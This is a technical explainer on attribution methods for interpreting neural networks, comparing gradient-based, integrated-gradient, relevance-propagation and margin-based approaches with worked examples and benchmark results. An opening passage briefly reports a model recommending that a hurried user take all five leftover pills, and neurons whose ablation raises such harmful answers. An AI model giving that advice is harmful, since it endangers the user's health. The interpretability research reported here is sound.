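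On the Dallas question, ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the model's probability for "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most other groups had little effect. In another experiment, a user in a hurry asks which of five leftover pills to take, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five. Setting a group of 13 neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, and doubling their activations lowered it to 20%. Zeroing the neurons also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so it did more than remove a safety check.

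These results show that neurons can support useful explanations, but not that learned features are unnecessary. Arora and colleagues needed about as many neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they got broadly similar results in two Gemma 2 models. Their comparison was fair to the autoencoders in allowing the autoencoders' error terms into the selected set, but it used a simple grammatical task and didn't include transcoders. *ADAG* uses neurons throughout, so it doesn't compare them with learned features.

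Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons and found that transcoders gave clearly better results for both interpretability and the completeness of the graphs. However, they selected neurons by setting all activations below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test neurons chosen by their contributions. The objection is reasonable because a threshold also removes weakly active neurons that have large effects.

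A bigger disadvantage of neurons is that the result is harder to interpret. One of the most important neurons in the subject-verb experiment has an automatic description that mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones. The researchers had to look through examples before they concluded that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English. An edge from this neuron may be accurate, but we would need to do the same work before it explained anything.

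## Other references and other ways to pass credit back

Activation times gradient can be badly wrong when the higher unit's response is nonlinear between the reference and the actual input. Researchers have tried to fix this by averaging the gradient over several points or by changing how the backward pass handles nonlinear steps.

### When the response has levelled off

Suppose two lower-layer features, with activations x1 and x2, reach a higher unit through one ReLU unit in between:

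y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

y rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, and then y stays at 1. When x1 = x2 = 1, the middle unit outputs 0 and a small change to either feature doesn't change y. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both contributions, even though y would be 0 if neither feature were present. This problem is called *saturation*.

Other measures give different scores on the same input:

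| Measure | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | Would a slightly stronger or weaker feature change y? |
| Removing one feature | 0 | 0 | Does y need this feature when the other is present? |
| Adding one feature to a state with neither | 1 | 1 | Is this feature enough by itself? |
| Removing both features | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | How much do the two matter together? |
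| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much did each add as both rose together from zero? |

These scores are all correct, but they measure different things. Nanda makes a similar distinction between the two directions of activation patching. Copying an activation from the original run into a contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If either of two features is enough on its own, the necessity test misses both.

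If we check the scores by ablating one feature at a time, we won't see the problem, because those results are zero too. We have to ablate both features together to see it.

The product can also be larger than a feature's effect. In the four-feature example, feature B scored 1.5, but removing it lowered the unit's activation by only 0.7.

### Integrated gradients between two layers

Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole route from the reference to the actual activations. If a is the list of actual activations in the lower layer and r is the list of reference activations, the score of feature i is

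IG_i = (a_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂a_i dt, with the gradient taken at r + t(a − r)

All the features move together in a straight line as t goes from 0 to 1. In practice, we average the gradient over a limited number of points on this path, often ten or more. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and each feature scores 0.5.

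Integrated gradients make less difference between neighbouring layers. In the earlier example with features A, B, C and D, the higher unit starts to fire when the features reach 2/9 of their actual activations. Its gradient is nonzero only for the remaining 7/9 of the path, so every contribution shrinks to 7/9 of its size. A's score goes from 0.4 to 0.31, B's from 1.5 to 1.17 and D's from −1.0 to −0.78. The scores now add up to 0.7, the unit's activation, but the ranking is the same. For a ReLU unit one layer up, integrated gradients can't change the order of the features, because the ReLU's slope at each point on the path is the same for all of them. They can change the order only if there are other nonlinear steps between the features and the unit.

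### Conductance

Researchers first used integrated gradients to score a network's inputs, such as pixels. *How Important Is a Neuron?* extended the method to hidden units by measuring how much of the inputs' credit passes through each one, a quantity it calls *conductance*. If x is the actual input and x′ is a reference input, the conductance of hidden feature i is

Cond_i = Σ_k (x_k − x′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂a_i × ∂a_i/∂x_k dt

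The sum covers every input k. The original implementation was slow, which limited one of the tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum is unnecessary. Along the path, each input changes at the rate x_k − x′_k. If we multiply each rate by that input's effect on a_i and add up the results, the chain rule gives the rate at which a_i itself changes. The formula becomes

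Cond_i = ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂a_i × da_i/dt dt

This version is called Neuron Integrated Gradients. We run the network on a series of inputs between x′ and x, multiply the gradient at each step by the change in a_i since the previous step, and add up the products.

Conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, but the path usually bends because hidden activations don't change in proportion to the input. Its scores can therefore differ from those for a straight path between the same two hidden states. For example, a feature that is inactive at both ends but active in between always scores zero on the straight path, even though its conductance can be positive or negative.

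The evidence for conductance is mixed. *How Important Is a Neuron?* compared scores for channels in GoogLeNet with the effects of ablating those channels one at a time. Activation times gradient correlated with the measured effects at 0.92, conductance at 0.79, and activation alone at 0.07. The paper argues that this test favours activation times gradient, because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient. That seems right, since both ablating single channels and taking gradients can miss features that substitute for each other.

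Conductance did better in a second test, which used each method to choose channels important for a class and then trained a small classifier on those channels. With five channels, the classifier was 68.9% accurate using conductance and 56.9% using activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the accuracies were 87.8% and 84.4%. This test measures how well the channels identify a whole class, so it is only indirect evidence about what caused one response.

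### Completeness and the case for a straight path

Integrated gradients satisfy *completeness*, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the higher unit's actual value and its value at the reference. In the saturation example, the two scores of 0.5 add up to the difference of 1, whereas the plain product's scores add up to 0.

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. If we switch on x1 first and x2 second, x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0, which also adds up to 1. To choose between such answers, supporters of integrated gradients start from a list of requirements:

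- The scores are complete.
- If the higher unit is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- A feature that can't affect the higher unit scores zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function give the same scores.

These requirements leave only methods that add up gradients along some path, or that average over several paths. A further requirement, that the scores behave sensibly when we rotate the axes, leaves only the straight path. If we choose axes so that the first one points from the reference to the actual activations, nothing changes along the other axes. They should therefore get no credit, but a path that bends away from the first axis can give them some.

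Activation times gradient also gives an inactive direction a score of zero, so the argument about rotation doesn't count against it. The case for using integrated gradients instead so depends on completeness. The rotation argument also doesn't help us choose features. If we make the activation vector itself an axis, that axis gets all the credit on every input, which is correct but uninformative.

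One objection is that we have no reason to care about the gradient near the reference. With every feature at zero or at its average, the network may be in a state that no real input produces, yet integrated gradients weight that part of the path as much as the part near the actual input. Another objection is to completeness itself. When causes interact, there may be no sensible way to divide the result between them, so we may not be justified in always dividing it fully. The reply is that scores with no fixed total are hard to interpret as shares of anything. I find the objection stronger than the reply in a case like saturation, where "either feature was enough" is a better explanation than "each contributed half".

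Which method takes less compute depends on how many scores we need. For a single pair of units, ablation takes one run and integrated gradients might take ten. To explain one unit in terms of 2,000 features, ablation takes 2,000 runs and integrated gradients still take about ten. Ablation can take less compute again if we want to connect every unit in one layer of 2,000 to every unit in the next. Each ablation shows the effect on all the higher units at once, so 2,000 runs are enough, while ten-step integrated gradients need 20,000 backward passes unless we write special code for that type of layer.

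### Zero, the average or a contrasting input

Every feature's contribution is relative to a reference, and the choice of reference can reverse the contribution's sign. Here are the contributions to the pre-activation in the four-feature example, with three possible references. The features' average activations are 3, 0.1, 0.02 and 2, and their activations on the contrasting input are 4, 0, 0 and 3.

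| Feature | Relative to zero | Relative to the average | Relative to the contrasting input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

D suppresses the higher unit, so its contribution relative to zero is negative. But D is less active on this input than on the contrasting one, which helps explain why the unit responds more strongly to this input.

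Zero is the natural reference for measuring the effect of a feature's presence, provided that zero means the feature is absent. The average is better for finding what was unusual about an input, but a higher unit's activation at the average feature value can differ from the unit's own average activation. Suppose x is 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, and a higher unit computes max(0, x − 1). The average of x is 1, where the unit's activation is 0, but the unit's average activation is 0.5. When x = 2, integrated gradients from the average of x give a score of 1, although the unit is only 0.5 above its average.

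A contrasting input gives the most specific comparison. Nanda uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same prompt with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The correct name changes, but both prompts are in English and call for a name, so the features that detect those facts mostly cancel out. This comparison helps find how the model chooses between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

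*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers can construct such pairs for tasks based on templates, but that this is much harder for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps.

### Attribution patching and its failures

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a feature's activation with its value on a contrasting input:

(reference activation − actual activation) × gradient

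With a reference of zero, the estimate is the feature's contribution with the sign reversed, because it predicts the change from removing the feature. Nanda found that the estimate worked well for the outputs of most attention heads and layers in GPT-2 Small, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A straight-line estimate suits small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one. The first MLP layer seems to extend the model's word representations, and there is little reason to expect a smooth, straight response between one word and another.

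*AtP* identifies two ways attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and the first token's score is 6 higher, so it gets 99.75% of the attention. If a replacement makes its score 6 lower than the other token's, its share falls to 0.25%. The slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of about 3 percentage points instead of more than 99. *AtP* proposes recalculating the attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

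The other problem is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.1, and the component drops down the ranking. GradDrop reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass once for every layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. The effects are then less likely to cancel, but the average loses the sign, which we need to explain why a unit fired.

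*AtP* highlights three neurons that GradDrop moved far up the ranking. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Some methods keep a single backward pass but replace the slope at each nonlinear step. Ancona and colleagues proved that two popular methods, DeepLIFT and a common version of LRP, both work this way. If a unit has pre-activation z on the actual input and z_r on the reference input, and f is its nonlinear function, the methods compare as follows:

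| Method | Factor in place of the slope | Multiply the result by |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | f′(z), the ordinary slope | a_i |
| LRP | f(z) / z | a_i |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z_r)) / (z − z_r) | a_i − r_i |

The rest of the backward pass is the same as usual, so researchers can implement these methods in standard software by changing the gradient of the nonlinear functions.

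LRP doesn't solve the saturation example, because in a ReLU network it gives the same scores as activation times gradient. DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the reference and the actual input. The middle unit's pre-activation goes from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so the average slope is (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 0.5. Both connecting weights are −1, so each feature scores 0.5, as with integrated gradients but without the extra steps.

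The two methods don't always agree, because multiplying the average slopes of successive layers doesn't generally give the average slope of the whole calculation. DeepLIFT can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful results with functions that aren't zero at zero. For example, for a sigmoid with a pre-activation of 0.01, f(z) / z is about 50, although the true slope is about 0.25.

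Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared DeepLIFT with Neuron Integrated Gradients on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons that differed most from the reference and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for Neuron Integrated Gradients with ten steps and 255.3 for the plain gradient times the difference from the reference. It was 145.7 for DeepLIFT with its default settings, which add a second rule for some layers. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for Neuron Integrated Gradients. The researchers warn that multiplying the gradient by the difference from the reference may not work as well elsewhere because of saturation.

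### RelP

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, applied LRP's approach to attribution patching in transformers. They keep the difference between the two activations but multiply it by a coefficient from a modified backward pass. The main changes are these:

- Attention patterns and normalization divisors count as constants, as they do in attribution graphs.
- GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that many transformers use instead of ReLU, count as multiplication by a fixed number. This is the factor f(z) / z from LRP.
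- When the model multiplies two quantities together, each receives half of the gradient.

In attention scores, a query feature and a key feature each get credit for their whole product, so the product is counted twice. Halving the gradient prevents this.

Treating the divisor as a constant prevents the opposite problem. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and we want to explain the first output, 0.6. Activation times the ordinary gradient gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The sum is always zero with this kind of normalization, because doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. With the divisor fixed, the scores are 0.6 and 0.

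Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to identify who received an object. In their most striking result, for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with measured patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. They also used RelP to select sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. These features preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those chosen by ten-step integrated gradients, with much less computation.

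### GIM and redundant attention

Holding the attention pattern fixed leaves the pattern unexplained. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the gradient through softmax, the function that converts attention scores into shares.

Their example is a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens and copies the value 1 from both. A third token has the value 0 and gets no attention, so the output is 1. If we remove either of the first two scores, softmax gives the other token all the attention and the output is still 1. If we remove both, the output falls to 0. This is the saturation problem again, and the gradient for both scores is zero.

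GIM (gradient interaction modifications) runs the model normally but calculates the gradient as if softmax had a higher *temperature*, which makes the shares more even. If the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, the shares are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient for the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the shares become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the gradient rises to about 0.015. This is still tiny compared with the effect of removing both scores, so the method enlarges the gradient but doesn't measure the joint effect. GIM also holds the normalization divisor constant and halves the gradient where two quantities are multiplied.

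Edin and colleagues defend the higher scores with an example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, but we hold both soldiers responsible. Edin and colleagues would not credit a component that becomes active only after we remove another. This account of causation is reasonable, but it means that GIM deliberately departs from what one-at-a-time ablation measures, whereas the softmax repair in *AtP* is meant to match it.

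The experiments don't show conclusively why GIM works. Changing the temperature also affects the gradient in other ways, and it sometimes made the scores worse for one model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Edin and colleagues tested how much a model's output fell when they removed the input tokens that each method scored highest. For Llama 3.2 1B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the output fell by an average of 62% with GIM, 60% with AttnLRP, 39% with gradient × input and 28% with integrated gradients. When they scored hidden representations in the same model, GIM did best in early layers, while integrated gradients were slightly ahead in middle and late layers.

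Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested how well several methods predict the effect of patching one component at a time. Their own method adds a correction for curvature. If δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target, the estimate becomes

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The correction takes one more backward pass for each component. For large changes, the method splits δ into several steps and corrects each one. In a network made only of ReLU layers, the second derivative is zero except at the corners, so a single correction would add nothing. It can help in transformers because softmax, normalization and GELU are smooth.

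The errors below are percentages of the range of measured effects, for the five components with the largest measured effects. "IOI" is the task of identifying who received an object, and "greater-than" involves comparing numbers.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
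| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run | 30.6 |

Five corrections and integrated gradients usually gave similar results, and both beat attribution patching. A single correction made the estimate much worse for Pythia-410M, where the changes in activation were too large for one correction. Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on Llama because they estimated it would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. They also didn't include RelP or the repairs from *AtP*, so the table doesn't show which method is best overall.

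Zhang and Wang use "integrated gradients" to mean a different method from the one in the saturation example. They move one component at a time and keep the others fixed. With enough steps, this gives exactly the effect of patching that component, so both features in the saturation example would score 0. The 40.6% error on factual recall is therefore puzzling, since ten steps should remove most of the error that comes from curvature.

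GIM did worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but it aims to give credit to components that can substitute for each other, and a test that replaces one component at a time counts that credit as an error. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a circuit built from them will reproduce the model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for finding circuits, came from a version of integrated gradients that moves the whole input between two prompts. Nearly all of these comparisons use the model's final output as the target, so they are only indirect evidence about explaining a hidden unit.

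Zhang and Wang also offer a way to find unreliable estimates before checking them. They divide the size of the curvature correction by the size of the original estimate, and treat a high ratio as a warning. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest measured effect on the IOI task but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it to 12th. On Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off.

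## Absent features, joint causes and thresholds

Averaging the gradient or changing the backward pass can make a feature's score more accurate, but each feature still gets only one number. Some explanations can't be expressed with one number per feature. A unit may fire because a feature is missing, because two features are active together, or because a competing unit falls just short of a cutoff.

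### When a silent feature matters

In the four-feature example, feature C has an activation of 0 and a weight of 5, so its contribution is 0. Suppose C usually has an activation of 0.4 on inputs like this one. Relative to that reference, its contribution is (0 − 0.4) × 5 = −2.0. The higher unit's pre-activation is 0.7, but it would have been 2.7 with C at its usual level. C's absence therefore explains well why the unit responded so weakly, yet activation times gradient gives C a score of 0.

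A unit can also fire because a feature is absent. Feature D, for example, has a weight of −0.5, and the unit fires when D's activation is 0 but not when it is 4. At 0, activation times gradient gives D a contribution of zero, even though D's absence lets the unit fire. Measured against a baseline of 4, D's absence contributes (0 − 4) × (−0.5) = +2.

If we use C's average of 0.02 as the reference, as in the earlier table of references, its absence contributes only −0.1. Sparse features are at zero on most inputs, so their averages are close to zero and their absence almost never looks important. Using an input on which the feature is active as the reference gives a larger score, but we need some idea of what is missing to choose one.

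We can't check these scores by ablation, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Instead, we have to switch the feature on at a typical level and measure the change in the higher unit.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of cause in image networks in *What is Missing?* and called it an *encoded absence*. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can implement such a neuron with a negative weight on a detector for the concept and another source of positive input for the detector to suppress.

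A small network was trained to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that detects red and blue pixels and a negative weight from one that detects green. On an image with no green pixel, integrated gradients gave all the credit to the red and blue pixels. But images of both classes had between 8 and 12 red and blue pixels, so these pixels carried no information about the right answer.

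Hesse and colleagues address this by scoring the same output on images from other classes. On an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a negative score for the "no green pixel" output, which shows that it suppresses the output. For a hidden unit, we could similarly calculate contributions to its pre-activation on inputs where the unit is inactive. Features with large negative contributions are possible suppressors, and we can then check which of them are inactive on the input we want to explain. Hesse and colleagues warn that attribution scores are noisy, so a negative score alone doesn't prove that a feature is a suppressor.

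They also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activations were these:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the channel most | Patch that activates the channel least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
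| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while random patches removed about a tenth. The evidence is weaker for the vision transformer, where random patches caused 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. The researchers used the most suppressive patches they could find for each channel, so the test shows that strong suppressors exist but not how often their absence matters in ordinary photographs.

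Some of the suppressors made sense as a way to tell similar classes apart. One ResNet-50 channel responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. If a Border Collie's snout is hidden, the lack of Leonberger features can still help the network identify the dog.

Overlooking absent features can have practical consequences. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions on a dataset in which every benign image contained a colourful patch and no malignant image did. A common remedy penalises the network for crediting the patch when it predicts "benign". With this penalty, the network still correctly classified only 17% of malignant images that contained a patch, because it had learned to treat the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers also penalised the patch's negative effect on the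 "malignant" score, accuracy on these images rose to 43%.

### A suppressor that was itself suppressed

A feature can activate a unit by switching off something that would have suppressed it. Suppose a language model has a feature k for familiar names, a "can't answer" feature n, and a unit y that promotes an answer:

n = max(0, 4 − 3k)  y = max(0, 3 − n)

When k = 2, the pre-activation of n is −2, so n = 0 and y = 3. If we remove k, n rises to 4 and y falls to 0. The familiar-name feature is therefore necessary for the answer, but neither feature gets any credit:

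| | Familiar name (k) | "Can't answer" (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of y | 0 | −1 |
| Contribution to y | 0 | 0 |

The "can't answer" feature scores zero because it is inactive, and the familiar-name feature scores zero because its only route to y passes through an inactive unit, which blocks the gradient. Integrated gradients from k = 0 would give the familiar-name feature the full score of 3, but wouldn't show that it worked by turning n off. To see that, we have to make n's pre-activation the target, which gives k a contribution of 2 × (−3) = −6.

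Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, we need to know why its "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Attribution graphs don't normally show this because they contain only active features. Researchers can add an inactive feature that they suspect matters, but then they need a hypothesis before they start, and the graphs were meant to let them explore without one.

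Choosing among tens of millions of inactive features is difficult. For this circuit, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. About a hundred features are active at each token, so this search would need about 2,000 runs for a twenty-token prompt, one for each active feature at each token.

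Such a search would find many irrelevant features. In their work on pruning, Khakzar and colleagues showed that removing one neuron can activate others that played no part in the original response, and they argued that these neurons don't belong in the explanation. I think both positions are right. A feature that activates only after an ablation did not contribute by being active, but its inactivity may still have mattered if it would have suppressed the unit. The sign of its weight helps distinguish the two cases.

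The search could also miss important features. If two familiar-name features each suppressed n strongly enough to keep it silent, removing either one alone would leave n inactive, so we would have to remove both to see their effect.

Active suppressors are easier to find. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of attribution graphs in diffusion models, reports that they appear as negative edges. In that study, switching the model from one concept to another required changing both the features that were present and the features suppressing the alternative. But a graph can show suppression only if it includes the suppressed feature, because every edge needs a target as well as a source.

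Data from many inputs can also hide inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active together with it, because it prevents the other from firing. Some connections between learned features are meaningless interference, but filtering them out by discarding connections between features that are rarely active together would also discard the inhibitory connection.

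### Two features that work together

Suppose a unit fires only when two features are both present:

y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

With x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are 1, so each feature gets a contribution score of 1. Each score exactly equals the drop in output when we remove that feature alone, because removing either one silences the unit. But the scores add up to twice the output. They are also the same scores that the features would get from y = x1 + x2, where each feature adds 1 whether or not the other is present.

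Integrated gradients from zero correct the total by giving each feature 0.5. The saturation example, in which either feature was enough, also gave each feature 0.5. So the plain product can't distinguish "both are needed" from simple addition, and integrated gradients can't distinguish "both are needed" from "either is enough":

| Measurement with x1 = x2 = 1 | Addition | Both needed (AND) | Either enough (OR) |
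|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each feature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for each feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in y when we remove one feature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in y when we add one feature to a state with neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The *interaction* in the last row is

y(both) − y(only x1) − y(only x2) + y(neither)

The interaction between two features is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. It is positive when the effect depends on having both features, and negative when one can substitute for the other. It is a property of the pair, so we can't recover it after dividing it between the features.

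A better formula for the individual scores can't solve this problem. Two features that can each be present or absent produce four possible states. If we know the output with neither feature present, we still need three more numbers to describe the output in the other states, but we have only two scores. With ten features, we would need 1,023 numbers but have only ten scores. A list of scores describes the unit completely only if the features' effects are additive.

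Multiplication causes the same problem. If y = x1 × x2 with x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, the output is 6. The gradient is 2 for x1 and 3 for x2, so each contribution is 6 and the total is 12, twice the output. Each contribution is again the exact effect of removing that feature, because setting either feature to zero makes the output zero. With three features multiplied together, the contributions would add up to three times the output.

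RelP and GIM halve the gradient, which gives each feature a score of 3. Integrated gradients give the same scores. The total is right, but judging by the scores, one would wrongly expect half the output to remain after removing one feature.

Multiplication is common in transformers, for example in Llama's gated neurons and in attention scores. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the credit to pairs of query and key features, but this makes the list of causes much longer. With 100 active features on each side, the list has 10,000 pairs instead of 200 features.

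### Finding out which kind of interaction it is

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a language model as parts of AND, OR or ADDER gates, where an ADDER sums its inputs. The paper compares the two directions of activation patching. *Noising* puts an activation from an altered prompt into the original run, and *denoising* restores an original activation in the altered run.

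Noising tests which inputs are necessary, so if we test inputs one at a time, it detects both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and either method detects both inputs of an ADDER.

Gradients fail in the same cases. In our examples, the AND unit's gradients are 1 when both features are present and 0 when neither is. The reverse is true for the OR unit. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates miss OR gates entirely in noising and AND gates entirely in denoising. Methods that remove components one after another do somewhat better, because removing the first input of an OR gate makes the second necessary.

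Chen and colleagues search for connections by both noising and denoising, then compare the results. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. In the language models they studied, OR gates usually joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. The same test with activation times gradient would need only two gradient calculations, one on the actual input and one on the reference input.

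The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The categories are also idealised, since a unit with fixed weights can behave partly like an AND gate and partly like an ADDER. If both inputs to our AND unit have an activation of 2 instead of 1, the output is 3, and it falls to 1 when we remove either input. Each feature can now activate the unit by itself, but together they produce 1 more than the sum of their separate effects.

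Even when we know that a feature belongs to an AND gate, we have to ablate features in pairs to find its partner. Testing every pair is practical for a short list of the highest-scoring features, since ten features form only 45 pairs, but 2,000 features form almost two million. The short list will leave out OR inputs that scored zero, so we should also choose candidates from the denoising results.

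### Features selected by a cutoff

In a TopK sparse autoencoder, a feature's activation depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own. The autoencoder calculates a pre-activation for every feature, keeps the k largest positive ones and sets all the other features to zero. The public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, for example, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token.

Suppose k = 2, and we want to explain why a feature H is active. A lower-layer feature F contributes −0.3 to the pre-activation of a rival, R, and nothing to H or to a stronger feature, S:

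| Higher feature | Pre-activation | Activation | Pre-activation without F | Activation without F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| H | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| R | 2.8 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

H is active only because F suppresses R. But F contributes nothing to H's pre-activation, and changing F slightly doesn't affect H's activation either. Integrated gradients also give F a score of zero if the target is H's activation. H's activation jumps from 0 to 2.9 at one point on the path and is flat everywhere else, so averaging the slopes misses the jump.

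We can find F by explaining the gap between H and its closest rival, R. This gap is 2.9 − 2.8 = 0.1. F's contribution to the gap is its contribution to H minus its contribution to R, or 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. This is larger than the gap, so F determines which of the two is active.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026, preprint) calls this distance the feature's *margin* and measures how often interventions change the selection. Li used pairs of autoencoders at neighbouring layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Reducing the feature by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

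Such changes are common because some inactive features are very close to the cutoff, so a search for features that are "one ablation away" would return a long list for these autoencoders. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations.

### Selecting again after the gradient estimate

An ordinary attribution graph ignores changes in selection. It uses gradients to predict how much each higher feature's pre-activation will change, then applies these changes only to the features that were already active. Li's *margin graph* applies them to every feature and selects the k largest again:

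predicted activations = TopK(pre-activations + predicted changes)

When we set a lower-layer feature to zero, the predicted change is minus that feature's contribution. In the example above, an ordinary graph predicts that removing F will have no effect on the activations, but the margin graph correctly predicts that R will replace H. The margin graph is exact if the pre-activations change linearly, so its only errors come from curvature in the model between the two layers.

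Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. The median errors after setting one feature to zero were these:

| Model and layers | Selection rule | Ordinary graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 to 5 | TopK | 0.784 | 0.106 |
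| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The ReLU result suggests that the gradient was not the main source of error in the TopK pairs. Features also crossed the ReLU threshold in 69% of cases, but their activations rise gradually from zero, so these features accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ReLU and TopK autoencoders came from different software and had different amounts of training.

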